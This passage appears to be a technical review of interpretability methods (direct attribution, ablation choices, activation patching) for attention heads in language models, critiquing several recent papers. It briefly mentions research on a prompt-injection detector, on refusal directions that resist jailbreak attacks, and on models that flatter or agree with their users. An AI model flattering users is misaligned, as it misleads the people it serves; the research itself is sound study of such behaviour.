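Suppose $q \cdot x$ is 12 and $s$ is 2, so the logit difference $q \cdot x / s$ is 6. If one head supplies 4 of the 12, its attribution is 2 logits. But if removing the head also lowers $s$ to 1.6, the new difference is 8/1.6 = 5, a loss of 1 logit. Another head might write nothing along $q$ but heavily in other directions, so its attribution is zero. If removing it also lowers $s$ to 1.6, the difference rises from 6 to 12/1.6 = 7.5. Both discrepancies come from the change in $s$ and occur even if no later component responds to the removal.

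Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo-2 also normalise the output of the attention block before adding it to the stream. What head $h$ adds to the readout is then

$$\frac{d \cdot (g_o \odot a_h)}{s_o},$$

where $g_o$ holds the weights of this extra step and $s_o$ is the root mean square of the summed output of all heads in the layer. The split is still exact for a given run, provided that the researcher includes both factors. Projecting the raw head output gives terms that don't add up to the readout. The heads in a layer also affect one another's writes directly, since a head that doubles its output raises $s_o$ and shrinks what the others add.

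Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) ignored normalisation when they divided the output of a prompt-injection detector among its heads. The detector is a DeBERTa-based classifier, not a chat model. Their influence score multiplies each head's projection on the logit direction by two weights, one for the head's importance within its layer and one for the layer's importance in the network. The projection already grows with the size of the head's output, so the score partly counts size twice. The scores also no longer add up to the logit.

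The ablation results give no clear reason to prefer the combined score. Removing the six heads it ranked highest on correctly detected attacks lowered F1, a measure of detection accuracy, by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for heads chosen by projection alone. When heads were chosen on correctly accepted prompts instead, removing those chosen by projection alone lowered F1 more, by 0.015 compared with 0.009 for the combined score.

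### Separating heads after their outputs have mixed

Cirrincione (2026) argues in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that nothing downstream can recover the contributions of individual heads once the layer has summed them. Infinitely many sets of head outputs produce the same total, just as 5 could be 3 plus 2 or 1 plus 4. For BERT-Base, which has 12 heads per layer, he calculates that recovering one head's contribution leaves 704 unknown numbers per token, or 360,448 for a text of 512 tokens. If researchers faced the same limit, they could not attribute anything to heads.

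Researchers avoid the problem by recording each head's output before the model adds it to the others. The recording may be unnecessary when the heads' dimensions add up to the width of the residual stream, as in BERT-Base (12 × 64 = 768). Cirrincione notes that the map from the heads' mixtures to their sum is then generically invertible. Anyone who knows the output projection $W_O$ and the attention block's total output can use the inverse to recover each head's part. His theorem rules out this kind of linear recovery, so the theorem as worded is too strong.

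The claim does hold for a later component, such as the layer's MLP. The MLP receives the attention output already added to the rest of the stream, and that sum alone doesn't determine which part came from which head. Identical vectors from two different heads therefore have identical effects on the MLP. This supports the use of direct writes, because a head's effect downstream depends only on what it adds.

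Cirrincione also verified numerically that multiplying a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix, and its output matrix by the inverse, leaves the attention output unchanged up to rounding (a relative error of about $10^{-15}$). The coordinates inside a head are therefore arbitrary. This doesn't affect attribution, because the head's own output $a_h$, and so its direct write, also stays the same.

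### Effects that direct writes miss

Direct attribution gives no credit to a head that only changes where another head attends. Suppose an earlier head makes head A in the example above attend to the instruction, and without that earlier head, A's write would fall from 3.0 to 0.5. Direct attribution still assigns the full 3.0 to A and zero to the earlier head.

Later components can also erase a write. If a head in layer 5 adds 2 to the readout and an MLP in layer 12 subtracts 2 in response, the list of writes at layer 20 still contains both terms. The head may therefore rank near the top even though nothing of its write remains. Removing the head would hardly change the readout, because the MLP would no longer subtract 2. A write can also survive to the bottleneck but disappear before a later layer on which the behaviour depends.

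A head's output can have a real effect even if it is only weakly aligned with the direction being measured. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a model assembles a word from several tokens. Patching the outputs of three layer-1 heads together closed 39% of the gap under study. Their outputs had a mean cosine of only 0.053 with the direction of the word's canonical embedding, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. At a cosine of 0.053, the projection is about 5% of the output's length. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016. The heads' combined projection correlated moderately (0.52) with whether the model assembled the word successfully, though the experiment doesn't show that this small component produced the whole effect.

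The effect came almost entirely from the value vectors at the first token. Patching attention patterns changed very little, so what the heads copied mattered much more than where they attended.

All of these calculations take the direction as given, and the writes add up exactly even if the direction is a poor one. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) estimated refusal directions for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at two places: the output of an attention block and the accumulated residual stream. The direction from the attention output defended the models against attacks, while the one from the residual stream degenerated. Adding the same direction at either place reduced attack success by statistically indistinguishable amounts, so where the researchers estimated the direction mattered more than where they applied it. Only a test of behaviour would show which direction is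 worth dividing among the heads.

### Heads that feed a shared subspace

When a bottleneck has several dimensions, we must measure how much a head writes into the whole subspace. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a bottleneck of this kind, which forms when a model infers a word from its description. Their prompts gave example pairs of descriptions and words, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They used 1,854 concrete concepts. With 24 examples, Llama-3.1 70B gave exactly the right word 88% of the time.

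To find the subspace, they collected the states at the last token and looked for directions along which the concepts kept the same arrangement from the middle layers to the late ones. They then corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the component of the clean state inside the subspace. When they corrupted the example descriptions, restoring this component near layer 40 recovered 91% of the lost log-probability of the right word. It recovered 88% when they corrupted the example words, and 98% near layer 42 when they corrupted the query. Random subspaces of the same size recovered far less. These results make the subspace a much better candidate for a bottleneck than one that merely contains most of the variance.

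Xu and colleagues measured each head's contribution in two ways. Let $Y$ be the matrix of states projected into the subspace, with one row per concept, and let $\Delta Y_h$ be the same projection of the head's output. Contribution strength and alignment are

$$\alpha_h = \frac{\lVert \Delta Y_h \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{align}_h = \frac{\langle \Delta Y_h, Y \rangle}{\lVert \Delta Y_h \rVert\, \lVert Y \rVert}.$$

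Strength measures the size of a write regardless of its direction, and alignment measures whether it points the same way as the finished representation. Strengths don't add up to one. If two heads each wrote exactly half of $Y$, each would have a strength of 0.25. Combining the two measures gives a quantity that does add up:

$$\text{align}_h \sqrt{\alpha_h} = \frac{\langle \Delta Y_h, Y \rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

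This is 0.5 for each of the two heads. It sums to one over all components that have written to the stream by a given layer, as the shares along a single direction do.

Xu and colleagues also patched individual heads, correcting for the large number of tests. With corrupted examples, the heads that mattered were concentrated in layers 17 to 40, where the subspace forms. Those before about layer 38 attended mostly to the examples, and later ones shifted their attention to the query. In the early and middle layers, the heads that mattered had greater strength and better alignment than the rest. In late layers, their strength fell but their alignment stayed high. The researchers conclude that the earlier heads build the subspace and later layers use it.

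The patching results agree with the geometry, which is good evidence that some of these heads help to build the representation. The method is weakest for heads that act before the subspace appears. Xu and colleagues projected those heads' outputs onto the subspace of the first layer where one was available, hypothesizing that what a head writes persists and stays readable. If later components erase or transform it, the score will be wrong. The prompts also conveyed the task entirely through examples, so it is uncertain whether the same heads would matter when a prompt gives an instruction.

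### Sign errors that attention heads did not write

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, report a case in which a search for responsible heads found almost none. They studied mathematics solutions in which a model gets every magnitude right but writes one wrong sign. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus for a plus while expanding a determinant and gave the answer 323 instead of 83. They tested five open models on 4×4 determinants and integration by parts, using 3,253 cases that included correct solutions. They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and measured what they call the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's logit.

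In 70–100% of the errors with a clear lead, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. The table compares the direct logit attribution of the strongest head and the strongest MLP layer with the largest drop in the lead from removing any one tested head. Each cell gives the result for determinants first, then integration.

| Model | Strongest head, direct | Strongest MLP layer, direct | Largest loss from removing one head |
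|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.00 / −0.01 | 2.89 / 2.95 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.53 / 0.66 | 3.06 / 2.01 | 0.03 / not run |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.43 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 1.01 | 0.15 / 0.05 |
| Phi-4-14B | 2.89 / 3.99 | 1.72 / 3.35 | 0.46 / 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.36 / 1.01 | 1.12 / 2.44 | 0.17 / 0.12 |

The attributions and the removal results for Phi and for Qwen on integration come from the cases used to develop the analysis. The other removal results come from new problems.

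Direct attribution overstated the effect of removing some heads and understated it for others. Head 33 in layer 36 of Phi had the largest write of any head, and on both tasks its write was larger than any MLP layer's. Removing it reduced the lead by only 0.46 on determinants and 0.23 on integration, and the effect vanished when the researchers repeated the experiment. In Gemma, the late heads had direct writes of almost zero, but on the development cases for integration, removing one reduced the lead by 1.01 and removing another raised it by 1.36. The 1.01 reduction contradicts the paper's statement that no single head moved the lead by more than 0.46 on either set of cases.

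Agarwal and colleagues explain the Gemma result by indirect action, in which the heads influence later MLPs that then write the sign. This fits the removal results. However, Gemma 3 normalises attention output, and the researchers' formula for direct attribution, a component's output times the direction, doesn't account for this. Some of the near-zero values might therefore reflect the scale of the raw outputs. Checking whether all terms add up to the measured lead would show whether they do.

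Evidence for the MLPs comes from removing the sign direction from the outputs of five chosen MLP layers at once. On new integration problems, this cut Llama's lead from 14.61 to 7.52, while random sets of five layers reduced it by 0.29 on average. On determinants, Qwen's lead fell by 2.52, compared with 0.17 for its most important head. Removing all the attention in Qwen's layer 77 didn't reverse any signs. The same test of MLP layers failed for Phi, where the chosen layers reduced the lead on determinants by 0.19 and random sets reduced it by 2.70. The experiments rule out any one tested head as the cause in Phi, but they don't identify a small set of MLPs as the cause.

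Splitting the cases by the sign the model wrote shows the same difference between two MLP layers as between heads A and B in the invented example. On determinant errors, the MLP in Qwen's layer 75 added 1.74 toward minus when the model wrote minus and still added 0.72 toward minus when it wrote plus. Agarwal and colleagues call such a layer a "stamp" because it favours one sign whichever sign the model writes. The MLP in Llama's layer 79 added 1.13 toward minus when the model wrote minus and 2.99 toward plus when it wrote plus, which makes it an "amplifier" of whichever sign is already ahead. Averaging only the cases where the model wrote minus would give Qwen's layer the larger score, although Llama's layer separates the two outcomes far better.

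The researchers subtracted the minus direction from the outputs of the chosen layers at three times its measured strength. On new cases, this reversed between 4% and 93% of wrongly written minus signs, depending on the model and task. Phi had the most sharply localised errors but the fewest reversals, about 4% on both tasks, so even a well-located signal could be hard to change. A random direction of equal size reversed 1 of 923 cases across the whole experiment. In Llama, the subtraction also spoiled 131 of 138 determinant solutions in which the minus was correct, but none of the 72 in which a plus was correct. The direction therefore represents "minus" rather than "error", and a head that wrote to it would contribute to the choice of sign, whether right or wrong.

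The finding about heads applies only to late attention at one token. Per-head attribution covered only the last 13 layers, and the researchers removed 5 to 12 candidate heads per model, always at the position just before the sign. The MLPs that write the sign depend on earlier heads to bring them the matrix entries and the signs already written, and any of those heads could be giving the MLPs the wrong input.

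## Removing a head: choosing the ablation and the outcome to measure

A head's direct write describes a single run of the model. To find out what difference the head makes, researchers replace its output with something else and run the model again, which is called ablation. Kadem and Zheng trace ablation to 2019, when Michel and colleagues zeroed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed very little.

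To test one head on one prompt, the researcher first runs the intact model and records the bottleneck readout and a measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability of the right answer. In a second run, they overwrite the head's mixture of value vectors, $r^h$, just before the output projection $W_O$, let the later layers compute as usual, and record the same two numbers. The differences between the runs are the head's effects. Testing every head of Qwen3-8B takes 1,152 extra runs per prompt.

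Ablating a head may change which tokens later heads attend to. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a variant that prevents this by recording all attention weights in the intact run and reusing them in the ablated run. The ablation can then change what later heads copy but not where they attend. The two versions gave similar results in that paper, but the variant would miss a head that acts mainly by directing the attention of later heads.

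### Intervening before the output projection

Programmers make the replacement with a hook, a function that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the model runs. An easy mistake is to attach the hook to the whole attention block and zero one head-sized slice of its output. $W_O$ has already mixed the heads at that point, so each slice combines contributions from all of them.

Take a layer with two heads whose mixtures are the single numbers 2 and 3, and let

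$$W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Head 1 adds (2, 2) to the residual stream and head 2 adds (3, −3).

| Intervention | Output of the layer |
|---|---|
| None | (5, −1) |
| Zero head 1 before the projection | (3, −3) |
| Zero the first entry after the projection | (0, −1) |

The late hook removes part of both heads' contributions and leaves the rest of both in place.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) reports finding this mistake in an existing program and measures its consequences. The main experiments used GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads), and Huang repeated them on the smaller DistilGPT2. Neither model is instruction-tuned, so the results show how the method can fail but not how large the effects would be in a chat model.

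Huang's prompts listed four common words, then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. On 100 such prompts, the head effects measured with the late hook and the correct hook had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, again with no shared heads. The two methods differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head. This is about a sixth of the most important heads' effect of 0.412 nats, although Huang calls the two comparable. It is also more than twice the average effect of randomly drawn heads, which is large enough to scramble the ranking.

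A short test in Huang's code catches the mistake by checking that the hook zeroes exactly one head's slice of the projection's input and leaves all other entries unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removes heads cumulatively in several orders and adds a check that every order gives the same result once all the heads are gone.

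### What to put in the head's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can harm the model. Deletion removes information that the head supplied about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false or contradictory information, which can make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or behave as they never did in training. A researcher who wants to know what the head contributed wants to measure the harm from deletion.

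Suppose a model follows a flight instruction when the readout is positive and a colour instruction when it is negative. On a flight prompt, one head adds 2 to the readout and the other components add 1. On a colour prompt, the head adds −2. Replacing the head's output on the flight prompt with zero lowers the readout from 3 to 1, and the model still follows the flight instruction. Replacing it with the head's output from the colour prompt lowers the readout from 3 to −1, and the model follows the colour instruction instead. Half of that drop of 4 comes from removing the head's flight signal (deletion), and half from inserting a colour signal (spoofing).

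The four common ablations answer different questions:

| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | What happens if the head adds nothing? | Removes any constant that later layers rely on |
| Mean | The head's average output over a set of prompts | What happens if the head adds the same typical vector every time? | The average may be a vector that the head never produces |
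| Resample | The head's output on a randomly drawn prompt | What happens if the output is real but unrelated to this prompt? | Can insert information from the other prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do without information from this head? | The constant itself can supply whatever the test prompts have in common |

Li and Janson define the optimal constant as

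$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(M(x;\, a_h \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $x$, the first term in $L$ is its prediction with $a$ in place of the head's output, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. No formula gives $a^{*}$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Zero and mean ablation also insert a constant, so they can't do less damage than the best one. Resampling can't either, because its damage is an average over many fixed replacements, and an average is never smaller than its smallest term.

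The choice of replacement matters even in the invented four-head example from the discussion of direct writes, where the readout was 5.0 in the clean run and 2.0 in the corrupted run. The table shows how much the clean readout falls under each replacement, assuming that the outputs of later components stay the same.

| Head | Zero | Mean of the two runs | Value from the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
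| A | 3.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| D | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Zeroing makes head B look half as important as A, but replacing B's output with its mean of 1.45 lowers the readout by only 0.05. The negative values for D mean the readout rises when D's output is replaced.

If we resampled from the two runs equally often, A would lose either 0 or 2.5, for an average of 1.25, the same as under mean ablation. The two methods always agree on average when the outcome is a projection and no other component responds to the ablation. The constant that keeps the readout closest to its ordinary values in squared error also adds the mean amount. The methods differ once the outcome depends on later, nonlinear layers.

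Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP separately and measured how much the prediction changed. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

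| Ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this one's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson attribute all damage beyond that caused by optimal ablation to spoofing. By their account, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component does not come from losing the information it supplied. Of the ablation methods compared, zeroing also produces the component ranking that agrees least with the reference.

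Optimal ablation can hide a head's role in a bottleneck. If all the test prompts contain the flight instruction, the optimal constant can encode "flight" too, and the head that normally delivers the instruction will look unimportant. The prompts therefore have to include both instructions, as they also must for mean ablation to be useful.

Zero and mean ablation had similar effects in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, which removed only five heads. Zeroing is less reliable when a researcher removes everything except the chosen heads. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, describes a small set of heads that preserved much of a Llama model's accuracy when all other heads were zeroed. But zeroing that set did much less damage than zeroing the heads chosen by the study's main method. The paper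 suggests that the preserved accuracy may reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

Ablation names aren't standard. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "zero ablation" for setting a head's attention scores to minus infinity and "mean ablation" for setting them to their mean. If all the scores are equal, the head attends evenly and outputs the average of the value vectors, which still depends on the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), "random ablation" inserts the output of a different head rather than the same head's output on a different prompt.

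### What to measure

Recording both the readout and the behaviour distinguishes cases that look the same when only one is measured. If removing a head lowers the readout but leaves the behaviour unchanged, the model may have another route to the same answer, or later components may have compensated. If the behaviour fails but the readout does not change, the head matters for some other reason. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) zeroed each head of a small transformer and recorded only a measure based on effective rank, which changed most for the head in the first layer. This result shows which head affects the geometry most, but not whether the predictions depend on that head.

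An ablation's effect can be hard to measure by accuracy when accuracy is already near 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small supplied the right word on 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts and gave the right sum on none of 200 simple additions. No ablation could lower the addition accuracy, and one would lower the copying accuracy only if the right word stopped being the top prediction. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 nats for addition.

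A copying score of −0.83 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.44. An ablation that lowers the score by 0.41 nats reduces this probability by a third, to 0.29, but accuracy would not change if every other word stayed below 0.29. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of models that flatter or agree with their users, measures how far the whole next-token distribution moves. That distance also varies smoothly, but it doesn't show whether the right answer became more or less likely.

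Removing randomly chosen heads can also lower accuracy. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025), ablating random heads reduced average accuracy from 75.1% to 48.2% in Llama2-7B, but only from 81.1% to 77.9% in Llama3-70B. A ten-point drop after removing selected heads would therefore be weak evidence that those particular heads matter in Llama2-7B, but much stronger evidence in Llama3-70B.

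Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the 200 copying prompts, then measured those effects again on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads barely changed between the halves (a rank correlation of 0.974). On the new prompts, removing one of the five heads worsened copying by 0.412 nats on average. The mean was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. No set of either kind had a mean as large as the chosen heads', which gives p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws. These are averages of single removals, so they don't show what removing all five heads together would do.

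Huang's five heads are surprising for a copying task, since four are in the first two layers and one is in the last. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) lists three heads of GPT-2 small, in layers 5 to 7, that put at least 90% of their attention on the token to copy when a random sequence repeats. None of the three is among Huang's five. One of Huang's heads finds repeated tokens and another encodes position. Zeroing Huang's heads may remove information that the copying heads need, or it may disrupt the model more generally. Several copying heads may also do the same work, so that zeroing one has little effect.

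To see whether the effect was specific to copying, Huang subtracted the damage to addition from the damage to copying. Removing one of these heads did about 0.27 nats of damage to addition and 0.139 nats more to copying. Random sets of heads gave a difference at least that large often enough that p = 0.078. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. The overall effect on copying held up in that run, but the evidence that it was specific to copying did not. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats, with p = 0.001.

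Addition is a weak comparison task for a model that can't add. The model gives the right sum a typical probability of about 0.0006, and changes at that level may reflect how readily it produces any number. A task that the model can do would be more informative, and several such tasks would be better than one. Quirke subtracts the largest damage that removing a head does to any other family of tasks, which is a stricter standard than subtracting the damage to a single family.

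### Choices that chat models add

A head can contribute at several places in a chat prompt. Zeroing it at every token, as Quirke does, removes all these contributions at once. If the bottleneck is at the line break before the response, ablating the head only there removes what it writes there directly. Ablating it only at the instruction's tokens removes information that later heads could have copied to the line break. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) runs separate ablations for the role description, document, query, instruction and last token.

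The position also affects which mean to use. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) inserts a head's average output on natural text at all positions, which suits its measure, the loss on web documents. Heads can behave quite differently at chat-template markers, which ordinary text doesn't contain, so for a chat model the average should come from the same template token across many prompts.

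Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Each query head still has its own attention weights and its own block of $W_O$, so zeroing its output before the output projection removes only that head, as *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) notes. Zeroing the shared values would disable the whole group. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) ablates a head by shrinking its blocks of the query, key, value and output matrices, where each head has its own block of each matrix. In a model with shared keys and values, shrinking a head's key or value block would also affect the other heads in its group.

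*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* also warns against assuming that a head's width equals the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads. If a model has a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions and 32 heads of 128 dimensions each, dividing gives slices of 80. The slice taken for the second head would then cover entries 81 to 160, of which 48 belong to the first head and 32 to the second.

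Researchers must also decide whether to let the model write its own response or to score a prewritten one. Free generation is closer to normal use, but its results are noisy. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed about 5 to 10 heads at a time in two models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, then tested them on competition problems. The table gives the percentage solved on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems.

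| Heads zeroed | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Heads active only after reasoning training | 26.6 | 53.3 |
| Heads active only before it | 30.0 | 53.3 |
| Heads used for trivia questions | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Park and colleagues take the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 as evidence that the new heads matter, and the gains in the larger model as a sign that some heads confuse it. With 30 problems, the fall amounts to one problem and the largest gain to four. The models also sampled their answers at random, so differences of this size could be noise. Removing any of the three sets of heads raised the larger model's score, which makes an explanation specific to one set less likely. The smaller model's score of zero is a floor effect, so it doesn't show whether the model lost its ability to reason or could no longer write a usable answer.

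To score a prewritten response, the researcher gives the model each correct token in turn and adds up the tokens' log-probabilities. A loss of 0.05 nats per token is too small to notice at any one token, but over 100 tokens it comes to 5 nats and makes the response about 150 times less likely. This method hides some damage because the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. Scoring prewritten responses is better for ranking hundreds of heads, while generating responses is better for checking that the top few affect what the model writes.

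The hook also has to run on the intended tokens during generation. The software usually processes the whole prompt once, stores its keys and values, and then handles one new token at a time. A hook that runs only on the new tokens leaves the prompt's stored keys and values unchanged, so it tests the head's role in writing the response but not in reading the instruction.

### Removing only what reaches the bottleneck

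Replacing a head's whole output removes its write to the bottleneck along with everything else it writes. To isolate the write along a direction $d$ of length one, the researcher can remove only that component:

$$a_h' = a_h - (d \cdot a_h)\,d.$$

For a subspace, let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis. The edit becomes $a_h' = a_h - UU^\top a_h$. It is applied in the residual stream, after the output projection, but avoids the late-hook mistake because it subtracts only part of this head's own term.

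Suppose zeroing head A in the example lowers the right answer's logit by 2, while removing only A's component along $d$ lowers it by 0.5. Both edits lower the readout by 3.0. Most of A's effect on the answer therefore doesn't depend on what it writes to the bottleneck, although A is by far the largest writer.

Adler and colleagues used a subspace edit to study five heads in layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2 small whose outputs vary mainly with a token's position in the text. Three of these heads attend mostly to the first token. How strongly they attend to it depends almost entirely on the current position, so they write a varying amount of a nearly fixed vector. The researchers found a 20-dimensional subspace that captures 88% of the variance in the five heads' combined position signal. They removed this subspace from the heads' outputs and left the model's original position code in the residual stream.

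| What they removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| The subspace, from the five heads | 0.0117 |
| The same subspace, from layer-1 heads that don't write to it | 0.0003 |
| A random 20-dimensional subspace | 0.0011 |

The loss rose although the original position code was still there, which suggests that later layers also use the heads' version. The increase was largest for tokens inside numbers (0.028) and very small for punctuation (0.002), as one would expect if the signal helps the model keep track of sequences. The overall increase of 0.0117 nats is small, lowering the probability of a typical token by about 1%.

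Adler and colleagues describe the effect as 38 times that of the controls, but that ratio holds only for the layer-1 heads. The effect is about 11 times that of the random subspace. Both controls also remove much less, because the layer-1 heads barely write to the subspace and a random 20-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream contains on average only 2.6% of a vector's squared length. The experiment shows that the five heads' position signal matters, but it doesn't separate the importance of these directions from the amount removed.

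The choice between zeros and means arises here too. Removing the subspace completely also removes any constant that the heads write into it. The edit

$$a_h' = a_h - UU^\top(a_h - \bar{a}_h),$$

where $\bar{a}_h$ is the head's average output, keeps the constant and removes only what varies between prompts.

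## Swapping activations between prompts and following the path through the bottleneck

Researchers can test a head by ablation, which removes its usual output, or by activation patching, which replaces that output with the one the head produced on another prompt. If the two prompts differ only in their instruction, patching changes what the head contributes about the instruction and leaves most of its other contributions unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching to ablation in most situations because researchers can choose which fact about the prompt to change.

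### Patching one head, step by step

The flight and colour instructions make a suitable pair. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write both prompts in the model's chat template with the same query, such as "crow". The clean prompt asks whether the animal can fly, and the corrupted prompt asks for its colour. Check that the model answers both correctly.
2. Align the tokens. Rephrase the instructions until they have the same number of tokens, or patch only at positions that both prompts share, counting back from the end.
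3. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's output.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the outcome.
5. Run the corrupted prompt again with one head's clean output in place of its own, let the later layers recompute, and record the outcome. Repeat for each head.

Misaligned token positions can ruin the experiment without producing an error message. If the clean prompt is one token longer, its line break may be at position 41 and the corrupted prompt's at position 40. Copying the head's output from position 40 of the clean prompt to position 40 of the corrupted prompt would then replace its output at the line break with its output at the word "assistant".

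A convenient outcome $Y$ is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "Black" at the first token of the response. Chat models may open both responses with "The", which complicates this measure, so the researcher can ask for one-word answers or supply the opening words of the response. The recovered fraction for a head is the sufficiency fraction $S$ from the earlier bottleneck checks, computed by patching that head's output.

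If $Y$ is 3 in the clean run, −5 in the corrupted run and −3 after the patch, the head recovers 2 of the 8 points, or 0.25.

Averaging these fractions over prompts can mislead when the clean and corrupted outcomes are close on some prompts. Suppose a head recovers 2 of 8 points on one prompt and 0.1 of 0.1 on another. The average of the two fractions is 0.63. Dividing the total recovery by the total gap avoids the problem and gives 2.1/8.1, or 0.26.

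The pair of prompts also determines what kind of information a patch can reveal. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) built pairs that separate a rule from the word it selects. They gave Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary tokens in an ABA or ABB pattern. A shortened version with ordinary words might pair "sun pen sun, fox cup" with "pen sun sun, cup fox". The right next word is "fox" in both. A patch that carries only the answer from the second prompt to the first leaves the prediction at "fox", but one that carries the ABB pattern should make the model continue "fox cup" with "cup", which isn't the right answer to either prompt.

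Yang and colleagues measured how much each patch raised the logit of the expected new answer relative to the old one. They also used prompt pairs that kept the pattern but swapped the words in the last example. The heads that carried the pattern were in early and middle layers, and those that carried the word were in later layers.

Patching between the crow prompts can't show whether the head carries the instruction or its answer, since either would favour "Yes". Taking the clean output from a flight prompt about a penguin would distinguish the two. When that output is patched into the colour prompt about a crow, the model should answer "Yes" if the head carries the instruction and "No" if it carries the penguin's answer.

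### The two directions of patching

The five steps copy clean outputs into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They use "noising" for the reverse, copying corrupted outputs into a clean run. Denoising tests sufficiency and noising tests necessity, as $S$ and $N$ do for a whole site. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, offers both and uses noising by default.

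The two directions disagree when heads work together or duplicate each other. Suppose a behaviour depends on heads A and B, and the researcher patches only A:

| How the behaviour depends on A and B | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Behaviour fails |
| Either one is enough | Behaviour returns | No effect |

Patching one attention head, A, can miss its role when a behavior also depends on another head, B. If the behavior needs both heads, denoising (patching a clean activation into a corrupted run) misses A because B is still corrupted. If either head is enough, noising (patching a corrupted activation into a clean run) misses A because B is still clean. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore overlook one of these arrangements.

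Components in sequence raise a similar problem. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. In a corrupted run on random words, restoring the head's output doesn't recover "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output does, because it already reflects both words from the clean run. Restoring a late head can likewise recover most of a behaviour, because the head passes on a result that earlier heads produced. Denoising therefore tends to identify heads close to a bottleneck, while noising can reveal the whole chain that feeds it.

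#### When patching and ablation disagree

If heads A and B each copy the flight instruction to the line break, and one copy is enough for later layers, then the outcome is 4 when at least one copy arrives and 0 otherwise.

| Run | A delivers | B delivers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Flight | Flight | 4 |
| Clean, with A set to zero | Nothing | Flight | 4 |
| Corrupted | Colour | Colour | 0 |
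| Corrupted, with A's clean output | Flight | Colour | 4 |

Patching gives A a recovered fraction of 1, while ablation gives it an effect of zero. They disagree because corrupting the prompt's instruction changes what both heads deliver, which removes the redundant route through B. A's patched output is therefore the only source of the flight instruction in the corrupted run, whereas in the clean run it is one of two. Sen Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, where 122 heads were close to sufficient but largely unnecessary.

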